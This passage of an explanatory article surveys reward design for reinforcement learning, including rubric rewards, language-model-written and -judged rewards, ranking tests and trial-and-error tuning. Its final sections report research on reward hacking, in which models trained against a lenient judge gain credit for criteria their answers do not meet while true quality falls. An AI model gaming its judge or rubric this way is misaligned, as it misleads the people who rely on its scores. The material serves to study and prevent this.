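The researchers didn't count the new criterion as part of their method because it is close to what the physicians' criteria measure. But a designer can add any criterion the user cares about. The results suggest that both faults contributed, and that fixing both works better than fixing only one. Even with both fixed, a high score in one group can still partly offset a low score in another, because ProRubric adds the groups' scores together. After training with ProRubric, the model's medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 after training with the weighted sum.

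In medicine, the rubrics worked even better when the researchers trained the model to imitate a published collection of answers, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and coverage was about level with ProRubric's. A flawed score can do much less harm when it is used to choose among six finished answers than when a model is trained for hundreds of steps to raise it. But the imitating model lost accuracy elsewhere. Its larger version fell by 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while both reinforcement-learning methods gained about 7.

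### Where the harm did not appear

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other areas, using 200 prompts in each and the same four criteria for appropriateness in all three. The table shows the change from the untrained model. The last two columns show how often, excluding ties, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum.

| Area | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
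|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum improved the answers on every measure. In dialogue, appropriateness fell, but both judges preferred the trained model, one only slightly. The two judges disagreed almost completely about the science answers. The trained model's were more complete but also more repetitive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro put more weight on completeness when it compared whole answers.

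The type of criterion explains part of the pattern. In medicine, merely naming an item earned about a third as much as adding real content. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a particular quantity, naming items left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The model therefore had to add real content to raise its score, which made its answers longer but not empty. The researchers don't know why writing improved. The areas also differ in the number of criteria and the kind of task, and four areas are too few to separate the causes.

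A weighted sum can even be the better choice when the user wants breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how completely an answer covers a scholarly topic, the smaller model scored 62.9 with the weighted sum and 61.1 with ProRubric, which tended to leave out niche cases. Points for each part would also suit someone who wants a summary to index everything in a report. Someone who reads the summary to make a decision is closer to the medical case, because including eight easy parts can't make up for missing the main findings.

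## Letting a language model write or apply the reward

The summarizer's reward needs a value for each kind of part, a deduction per minute, a penalty for errors and possibly a gate or a cap. So far the user or the designer has supplied all of these, but a language model can supply many of them. It can write the reward as a program, judge each output against the user's sentences, or choose between pairs of outcomes so that an ordinary program can fit weights to its choices. The user's sentences contain no numbers, so with every method the model fills in amounts that the user never gave. The methods differ in how easily a person can find and correct those amounts.

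### The same two sentences on each route

| Route | What the model receives | What it produces | Where the missing numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | The two sentences and a list of what a program can measure | A reward function | The model writes them into the code before training |
| Judging outputs | The two sentences, a description of one output and a question | A verdict on that output | The model settles them silently with each verdict |
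| Comparing pairs | The two sentences and descriptions of two outcomes | A choice | A fitting program derives them from many choices |

Suppose a program can measure how many parts a summary covers and how many minutes it took. A model that has to write code might produce this:

`reward = 0.1 * parts_covered - 0.05 * minutes`

The line looks like a fair translation of both sentences, but it is the same reward that gave eight easy parts 0.6 and a full summary 0.5, so the system learned to leave out the main findings. If the model had written a penalty of 0.02 per minute, the full summary would have scored highest, and with a penalty of 0.25, the empty page would have scored highest. All three penalties fit "I prefer it fast", and the same model may write a different one each time. But the designer can see the number in the code and ask the user about it before training starts.

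A judging model reads a description of one output and answers whether it satisfies the user, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Four easy parts delivered after 2 minutes will probably get a yes, because they are part of a summary and arrive quickly. A full summary after 10 minutes gets a yes only if the model counts 10 minutes as fast. If it doesn't, training favours the partial summary. If it does, both summaries earn 1, and the system has no incentive to risk attempting the full one. The user's value of 0.4 for a partial summary is lost either way, because two reward values can't represent three levels. The designer could ask for a grade from 0 to 10, but then the meaning of a 4 depends on the model. The model will also miss invented findings unless the designer gives it the original report and asks about accuracy.

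On the third route, the model chooses between outcomes. Suppose the reward is 0.1 per part minus an unknown price c per minute, and the model makes three choices:

- It prefers ten parts after 10 minutes to four parts after 2, so c is below 0.6/8 = 0.075.
- It prefers four parts after 2 minutes to ten parts after 20, so c is above 0.6/18 = 0.033.
- It prefers ten parts after 14 minutes to four parts after 2, so c is below 0.6/12 = 0.05.

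The penalty for waiting must therefore lie between 0.033 and 0.05. The designer can show the three choices to the user, who can correct them without knowing anything about rewards. This user would wait only 12 minutes for a full summary, which implies a penalty of 0.06, so they would reject the third choice.

Comparisons don't help if the features are wrong. The program counts parts without distinguishing hard ones from easy ones, so a hard part adds 0.1 for content. It also takes three minutes, which subtracts between 0.10 and 0.15 at any time penalty in that range, so the fitted reward is again higher when the main findings are skipped. More choices of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

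### Judging outputs from a description

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of a language model to judge a system's behavior. The prompt contains a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the system did, and a question about whether it met the objective. The user can state the objective as a phrase or give a few examples. A small program turns the model's answer into 0 or 1, which any reinforcement learning method can use as its reward.

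One of their tests used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair. Kwon and colleagues simulated some users who rejected offers below 30% of the money and others who rejected offers below 60%, and left these thresholds out of the prompt.

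With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 judged offers about as well as a small model trained on the same examples. With a single example and a short explanation, only GPT-3 stayed accurate. Without the explanation, the accuracy of GPT-3's labels fell by 31.67% on average, and that of the trained players fell by 28.8%.

The summarizer's user may have such a threshold too. Someone who says "part of a summary is better than nothing" may still see no value in a summary of the introduction alone. Giving the model one rejected summary with a reason, such as "this has none of the findings", could convey the threshold without a number, but it would not show how much a four-part summary is worth.

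*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* collects more of this information from each user. In a conversation, one language model guides the user in criticizing examples of the system's behaviour and working out what they want. A second model reads the conversation and judges new behaviour for that user. In studies with 30 participants, its judgments were 9–12% more accurate than those made without the reflective conversation. Such a conversation could help a user who has never thought about how long they would wait for the main findings, though it may have helped create some of the preferences it records.

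A language model that judges outputs has to run on every one throughout training, which takes a lot of computation when a simulator produces thousands of runs at once. Reward code runs quickly and a person can inspect it, so much of the research on robots has used language models to write code instead.

### Writing reward code

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern for using language models to write rewards. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues describe in *ROOT* (2026) how Language to Rewards turned task descriptions into structured specifications, while Text2Reward turned them into executable code. Eureka added a search over reward programs. Its language model proposes several programs, a separate policy trains on each, and the model revises the best ones using statistics about each component of the reward.

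Many instructions concern the order of the work as well as the result. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) handles such instructions by splitting the reward into two levels. The high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the current situation s and the next subtask o. The low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the situation, the current subtask and a single action a. If the summarizer's user says "start with the main findings and keep the sentences short", the high-level reward covers the order and the low-level reward covers the sentence length.

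Qian and colleagues prove that such pairs of rewards can express preferences that a single reward for each situation and action cannot. For example, a high-level reward can express the earlier wish for a summary that is all bullet points or all prose, because it can be higher when bullet points follow bullet points and when prose follows prose.

Qian and colleagues' system, L2HR, generates both levels from a written description and adds them to an existing task reward. For the summarizer, the designer would keep the 1, 0.4 and −3 and let the model write only the terms for order and style, so a new wish would not require a new task reward. The model still chooses how large its terms are, and an oversized style bonus could outweigh the content. In their definition of the problem, the score for the finished behaviour is available only for the final evaluation, so the model can't use it to correct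 its terms. In their experiments, some with human participants, L2HR's agents completed their tasks and followed the descriptions better than agents trained with single-level rewards.

### Revising the code after watching the behaviour

Eureka's statistics can't show how a robot got its reward. A humanoid that throws a package to the target and one that pushes it there may get similar total rewards. Lee and colleagues therefore gave their Reward Design Agent (RDA) videos of the trained policies. A vision-language model, which reads images and text, divides the instruction into subtasks and writes reward code with a weighted term for each. After training, the model uses the videos to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score, and the model uses the descriptions to revise the subtasks and the code.

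The tests of RDA covered 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a simulated humanoid. GPT-5 wrote and revised the rewards over five rounds. GPT-4.1 then rated how well videos of the final policies matched the instructions, while the simulator recorded whether each task succeeded. The ratings and the success scores both run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop: matches instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: matches instruction | Humanoid: success |
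|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions much more closely than Eureka's but succeeded slightly less often. In the package task, an early version pushed the box to the target by leaning its body against it. It succeeded every time, but its match with the instruction was 0.30. The model detected the weak hand contact in the video and added a new term, the smaller of the two hands' contact scores. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a term of 0.1, whereas their average would be 0.5. The revised code multiplies the reward for moving the box forward by this term, so the robot gets almost no reward for progress unless both hands touch the box. After further revisions, the match rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28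 for Eureka.

The multiplication acts as a gate, because a factor of zero cancels whatever it multiplies. A language model that writes the reward, given examples of the summarizer skipping the hard parts, might add a similar gate, and the four-part summary would again score lower than an empty page.

Watching the behaviour accounts for most of RDA's advantage. In a test on two of the tasks, adding the video analysis raised the match with the instruction from 0.35 to 0.82, and then adding the subtasks raised it only to 0.84. Increasing the number of candidate rewards in each round from one to eight raised the match from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.0. Each candidate requires a full training run, which is practical in a fast simulator but rarely elsewhere. RDA struggled when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying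 to throw it.

*ROOT* records every attempt in a tree of experiments. Each entry holds the reward code, the trained policy, measurements, observations from videos and a note on lessons from the attempt. One language model proposes the next change, another criticizes the proposal based on earlier attempts, and a third chooses which earlier reward to revise and how. Because failed attempts stay in the tree, the search can return to a partly successful reward if a later change worsens the results.

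Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven movement tasks for simulated robots. A video-reading model scored how well the resulting policies matched the instruction, giving ROOT's an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. The advantage was smaller with human evaluators, who preferred ROOT in 51–63% of paired comparisons.

Two of the tasks required a robot to move "as fast as possible", which is close to the summarizer's second sentence. The table shows one of them, a running task, next to a trotting task for a four-legged robot. The measured score for trotting combines survival, keeping to the requested speed, leg coordination and smoothness. For running, it is the average speed multiplied by survival. LAPP, which the researchers adapted for this comparison, learns from a language model's preferences.

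| Method | Trot: video rating | Trot: measured | Run: video rating | Run: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 4.11 | 1.79 |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 4.11 | 7.08 |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 4.33 | 6.50 |
| LAPP, adapted | 3.94 | 0.0% | 4.33 | 3.42 |
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 4.33 | 6.99 |

The video ratings barely reflect speed. LAPP's runner scored half as high as ROOT's on the simulator's measure but got the same rating, and the runner with the highest measured score was rated lower than both. On the trotting task, Language to Rewards had one of the lowest measured scores and a rating almost equal to the best. A designer who wants a fast summarizer should therefore time it directly and use the model to judge qualities that can't be timed.

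### A reward that matches the wish but doesn't train

A reward can state a goal exactly and still work poorly for training. Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which exactly captures the goal of each tabletop task. Those policies succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 74% for policies trained on more detailed rewards written by people. A robot that starts with random movements almost never completes a task like plugging in a charger, so it almost never earns a reward to learn from.

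ROSETTA, another system that writes reward code from people's wishes, including wishes about speed, distinguishes whether the code matches the wish from whether a policy can learn from it. A trained policy's success rate depends on both, so a low rate doesn't show which is the problem.

Suppose the trained summarizer returns nothing but empty pages. If the language model set the penalty at 0.25 per minute, an empty page scores highest, and the code has to change. If the code gives 0 for an empty page and more for every correct summary, it ranks the outputs correctly. The summarizer may have failed too often early in training to discover the better outputs. In that case, it needs help with learning, such as temporary rewards for progress. The designer can tell these cases apart by calculating the reward for a few sample outputs by hand.

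### EARS: choosing between imagined outcomes

RDA and ROOT find faults by training a policy and watching it. This is too slow for some tasks and too dangerous for others, such as diabetes treatment, where flawed rewards would be tested on patients. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method for designing the reward without running the system.

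EARS starts with a brief description of the task and a list, in code, of what the system can observe. The user can add a description of their goals. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, then hold a structured conversation. They list goals that people might have, drop those that the available measurements can't capture, and write a short program to compute a feature for each of the rest. For setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, these programs might measure the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The conversation determines the number of features.

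The model also estimates a range for each feature over a whole run. If a feature can be between 0 and 1 at each step, its total over 192 steps can be from 0 to 192. A yes-or-no feature such as system failure doesn't accumulate over steps, so its value for the run is still either 0 or 1.

EARS then invents outcomes by picking a random total for each feature from its range. For the summarizer, one outcome might be ten parts, no invented figures and 1 minute, which no existing system could produce. A choice between such outcomes can still be informative, because it shows how much one feature matters compared with another. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, users had already answered questions about invented behaviour, but the method needed a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. EARS needs no such model because it invents only the totals.

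The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, so that whoever compares them can concentrate on one trade-off. To find an informative pair, the program checks whether all the weights that fit the choices made so far rank the same outcome higher. If they do, the question would add nothing. In the summarizer example, any penalty per minute between 0.033 and 0.05 is still possible after three choices. Asking whether covering ten parts instead of four is worth an extra 5 minutes would be pointless, because every penalty in that range gives the same answer. Asking about an extra 15 minutes would narrow the range.

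A person or a language model can make the choices. The language model reads the written specification and answers three times for each pair, and its majority answer becomes the choice. A linear program then fits the weights of the reward, which is a weighted sum of the features.

### How EARS compared with directly written code

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on setting lockdown rules, choosing insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, and controlling a group of self-driving cars in traffic. For each task they took two reward functions from earlier research and treated each as the true one. They compared EARS with a language model that wrote the reward code directly but could not test and revise it.

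Both methods received the same written specification, in either a realistic or a detailed version. To write the realistic version, a language model used a summary of the true reward to fill in a form about goals, outcomes to avoid and trade-offs. The researchers believe a careful person could write something similar. To write the detailed version, a model described the true reward from its code, including how its terms trade off. The table shows the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 if the designed reward ranks a set of runs exactly as the true reward does and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Each figure is an average over three repetitions.

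| Task and what the true reward covers | Realistic text: direct code | Realistic text: EARS | Detailed text: direct code | Detailed text: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risk and dose | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdown: illness, strictness, stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps, comfort | 0.27 | close to 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
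| Traffic: average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In the sixth case, the lockdown reward had an extra penalty for tightening the rules when few people were infected. EARS reached only 0.32 with the detailed text, but the directly written code reached at most 0.14.

The gap is largest on the insulin task with health risk. Direct code scored 0.16 there with no description of the goals, so neither specification improved its score much. Its results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard error of 0.29 on its score of 0.27, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The gap with the detailed text is more certain because the standard errors are smaller.

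EARS clearly did worse in one case, the traffic reward with three goals and the realistic text. One possible reason is that the text doesn't match the true reward used for grading. According to the text, the cars should reach the target speed "but not if it means driving aggressively (jerky) or following unsafely", but the true reward counts a violation of the safe gap only a tenth as much as speed. A model that followed the text would put safe gaps first and score lower. This can't be the whole explanation, since EARS reached only 0.20 even with the detailed text, which gives the correct ratio.

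No human labelled any of the comparisons. The same family of models wrote the specifications and made the choices, and it may interpret its own phrasing better than a patient's or a doctor's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is an open question whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that could never occur. They also trained no policies on the finished rewards, so the results measure how well the rewards match the wish but not how well a system would learn from them.

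In a separate set of experiments, the researchers used the true reward to make the choices. With 2,000 noisy comparisons, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. When the researchers skipped the conversation between the two models and used the raw measurements as features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07, so a good choice of features matters a great deal. These scores probably overstate how well EARS works. The true reward can't score imagined outcomes directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same runs they later used for the evaluation.

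### Comparing outcomes or stating trade-offs

The insulin results suggest that an exact statement of a trade-off can be of little use to a model that writes code. The detailed text for the health reward correctly specifies that one unit of "squared transformed glucose risk" counts as much as one unit of insulin, but it leaves out the formula for the risk. Under the true formula, a rise in blood sugar from 200 to 300 mg/dL counts as much as 2.3 units of insulin. A model could follow the same one-to-one ratio but define the risk as the square of the distance from 139 mg/dL, where the true risk is zero, with that distance measured in steps of 10 mg/dL. The same rise would then count as much as 222 units of insulin.

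The detailed text for the cost reward avoids this problem because its ratio compares quantities that any program can measure. In that ratio, one unit of insulin costs about 2.5 times as much as one time step with low blood sugar. Direct code scored 0.84 with that text, but it also scored 0.79 with the realistic text, which has no ratio, so the ratio may not be why it did well.

Code also has to set rewards for single steps, and small amounts add up over a long run. Suppose the code for an insulin run of 5,760 steps subtracts 0.1 at each step with slightly high blood sugar and 100 if the patient dies. A patient who survives with slightly high blood sugar throughout would lose 576 points, so a patient who dies early would score higher. Anyone comparing the two whole runs would prefer the one in which the patient survives.

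The experiments don't prove that the comparisons made the difference, because EARS also uses the conversation to design its features and makes many more calls to the language model. A fairer test would give a model the same features and ask it to write the weights directly, but the researchers report no such test. When the true reward was just the average speed, with nothing to trade off, directly written code did as well as EARS with far less computation.

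Comparisons also can't recover information missing from both the text and the features. If the summarizer's specification consists only of the two original sentences, a model that chooses between outcomes has to guess how long the user would wait, just as a model that writes code does. But its guesses are ordinary choices, such as a full summary after 14 minutes over a partial one after 2, so the designer can ask the user to make the few choices that most affect the penalty for waiting and leave the rest to the model.

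## Testing the reward before and during training

A designer can find many faults in a reward by hand, before training anything. Suppose the summarizer's current reward gives the content 0.1 for each part covered, capped at 0.4 if either hard part is missing, or −3 if it contains an invented figure. The designer then subtracts 0.05 per minute. The designer starts with the tests that take the least work, because each one may lead to a change in the reward before the next.

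### Outputs that should lose

The designer first scores some outputs that are easy to produce and that no user would want, next to a few honest ones.

| Output | Minutes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 10 | 0.50 |
| Four easy parts | 2 | 0.30 |
| Eight easy parts | 4 | 0.20 |
| Empty page | 0 | 0 |
| The whole report, copied out | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Ten invented paragraphs | 1 | −3.05, or 0.95 if the check misses the inventions |

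The copied report wins easily because it covers every part without inventing anything, and copying takes six seconds. The designer can fix this by giving no credit for content to any output longer than a tenth of the report. The invented paragraphs lose only if the check for invented figures works, so the designer should test that check on a few invented summaries.

Comparing the scores a reward function gives to two simple outcomes can reveal serious faults, even in published work. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and could calculate the relevant scores for nine reward functions. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

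### Exchange rates in plain words

The numbers in a reward imply exchange rates, which the designer can turn into questions for the user. At 0.05 per minute, the reward implies that the user would wait up to 14 minutes for a full summary instead of taking four easy parts after 2. This user's limit was 12, so the designer should undo the earlier rounding and set the price at 0.06. The new price leads to two further questions:

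- "If four easy parts took seven minutes, would you rather have an empty page at once?" Under the reward the answer is yes, because 7 × 0.06 is more than 0.4. A user who says no may need a discount in place of a fixed price, since discounting never puts the empty page first.
- "Would you rather have no summaries at all, or ten full ones of which one is wrong, if you can't tell which?" Nine correct summaries earn 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, and the wrong one loses 3.6, so the reward treats the two as equal. For a user who would give up on the system at one wrong summary in 50, the content of a wrong summary would have to be worth −19.

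Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the driving rewards to find the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. With the rewards of 10, 0 and −50 from the earlier driving example, five successful trips offset one crash. If each trip is 10 km long and the crash happens halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 km.

None of the nine published rewards required a car to be safer than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would score as well as a parked car. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is far too large for an error in that estimate to explain.

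A designer might deliberately set a low penalty for crashes, because an agent penalized too heavily early in training may learn never to move. Language models that abstained on every question had the same problem. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training, so that the final reward still reflects how much risk people accept.

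### Editing a good answer

Next, the designer edits a good summary, as in the ProRubric experiments, and checks that the reward moves in the right direction. With the new time penalty, the full summary earns 0.40. Deleting one of the two hard main findings, along with the three minutes it took, lowers the reward to −0.02. Deleting the other as well raises it to 0.16. Under the cap, one main finding without the other adds no credit but still takes time, so a system that can manage only one earns more by leaving it out.

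Knox and colleagues also recommend this comparison for behaviour that appears during training. The designer takes a run that shows a bad habit, changes it just enough to remove the habit, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

The designer can replace the cap with 0.25 for each hard part, 0.1 for each of the first four easy parts and 0.025 for each of the others. Removing one finding now lowers the reward from 0.40 to 0.33, and removing both findings lowers it to 0.26. A summary that leaves out the last four easy parts and arrives after 8 minutes gets the highest score, 0.42. The designer should show the user that summary before accepting the new numbers.

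Some faults are visible in the formula. Thirteen of the 19 driving publications gave rewards for how the car drove as well as for the result. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A formula can also count the same thing twice. If the summarizer is penalized for every minute and every token, both penalties may come from the user's single answer about waiting. Knox and colleagues also recommend writing down the whole problem, including the discount factor and when a run ends, because doing so may expose mistakes. Only one of the ten papers they studied most closely had done this thoroughly.

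### Comparing two rankings

The remaining test before training compares the reward's ranking of sample runs with the user's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It takes every pair of runs that the user has compared and sorts the pairs into four groups. P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the user. The coefficient is

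(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose the user ranks four outputs from best to worst, in the order of the columns below. The first two rewards and the last subtract 0.06 per minute. The third is a language model that predicts only whether the user would be satisfied.

| Reward | Full, 10 min | Four easy and one hard, 5 min | Four easy, 2 min | Empty | Coefficient |
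|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per part | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 per part, with the cap | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Yes-or-no judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| New values | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |

Four outputs make six pairs. The first two rewards each reverse one pair, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The yes-or-no judge gets three pairs right and ties the other three, which gives 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. It scores slightly higher even though it gives no extra reward for writing more than four easy parts. The designer should therefore check which pairs each reward got wrong as well as the coefficient.

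The result also depends on which outputs the designer includes. Suppose the user ranks eight easy parts after 4 minutes just below four after 2 minutes. Adding this output lowers the first reward's coefficient to 0.2, because that reward gives the eight easy parts 0.56, more than any other output. The capped reward's coefficient falls only to 0.6. Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing runs that differ clearly in behaviour, for instance by partly training systems on several rewards.

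The test set should also include gambles, because a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. In the earlier driving example, the reward gets a coefficient of 1 when the test set contains only success, parking and crashing, but 0.67 once Muslimani and colleagues add the policy that crashes 10% of the time. For the summarizer, a suitable gamble is the set of ten summaries with one wrong.

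Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. So does adding potential-based shaping, if the two runs in each pair start from the same situation. For the summarizer, the two summaries in each pair must be of the same report.

In one small task, the coefficients from 12 ranked runs, which make 66 pairs, agreed closely with those from 1,200 runs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient to discard poor rewards for a racing game before training on the rest. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict well above chance which reward would produce the better driver, but the search never collected more than 40. The comparisons came from a vision-language model that agreed with human judges 74% of the time, so a careful user might need fewer.

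### Tuning by trial and error

Many designers skip these tests and instead train a system, watch what it does and adjust the numbers in the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

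Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for it to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. The reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Even so, 53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most had judged each situation on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run. One expert reasoned that thirst was worse than hunger and gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

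Trial and error can also tie a reward to one training method. Of 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Some of the 15 cases may be due to chance, because an abandoned reward had to do better with only one of the three algorithms to be counted.

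Experiments without human designers support the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then repeated the training with a different discount factor or learning rate. The correlation between the old and new rankings, on the same scale as the alignment coefficient, was between 0.04 and 0.12. In a comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards, it was between −0.08 and 0.25. In this task, a reward's success with one set-up barely predicted its success with another.

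Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may use it to adjust temporary training aids, and they may change the reward itself if watching the system teaches them something new about what people want. For example, if users of the summarizer complain that it drops every caveat, the designer has learned about a missing criterion. Designers should avoid tuning such as raising the value of a hard part until one particular model happens to behave as intended.

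Designers can use the alignment coefficient to revise a reward without training an agent. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the same grid task. They picked the reward that trained better 93% of the time with the coefficient and 65% of the time without it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they had not. Both groups could see the return of every sample run, so the second group had the same information without the summary figure. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

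Designers still made 44 adjustments on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 without it. The researchers therefore built Soft-TAC, a version that a program can maximize. It scores each pair of runs as tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ is the return of the run the person preferred, G₂ is the return of the other, and α sets how sharply the score changes with small differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so one mistaken choice can't dominate the fit. On three standard simulated tasks, rewards learned with Soft-TAC did at least as well as those from the usual Bradley-Terry method.

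### Judges that give credit too easily

During training, the system produces outputs the designer did not anticipate, and a judge that handled the sample outputs well may fail on these. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but took no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

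Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of what the weak judge newly credited was missing from the answers, according to the panel. The true shares of false credits may be higher, because a credit counted as false only if every panel member rejected it. With the weak judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

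The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples here are for the summarizer:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. The rubric asks for both main findings, and the summary has one.
- In 34.6%, the judge read something into the answer. The rubric asks for a warning that the sample was small, and the judge infers it from the number of participants.
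- In 29.4%, the match was too loose. The rubric asks for the exact fall in costs, and the summary merely discusses costs.

A judge that gives full credit for a partly met criterion overrides the designer's decision about how much partial output should earn. Suppose one criterion gives 0.5 for reporting both main findings, and the judge gives the whole 0.5 to a summary that reports only one. Including the second finding then earns nothing more and loses 0.18 for the three minutes it takes, so training favours leaving it out. The designer should write a separate criterion for each finding and have a program combine the verdicts, adding them if one finding has value alone and multiplying them if it has none.

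This precaution is still necessary with a better judge. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions with both.

Consulting three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric into the trained model's prompt and sampled ten answers to each question. They then measured the probability the same model gave those answers without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability per token is the self-internalization gap. It approaches zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

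The gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two reached their best points within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own scores were highest at or near the end of training, so they were no help in deciding when to stop. But the gap measures progress towards following the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a poor rubric.

### A strict judge with an incomplete rubric

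Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric by having a panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers with and without it. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

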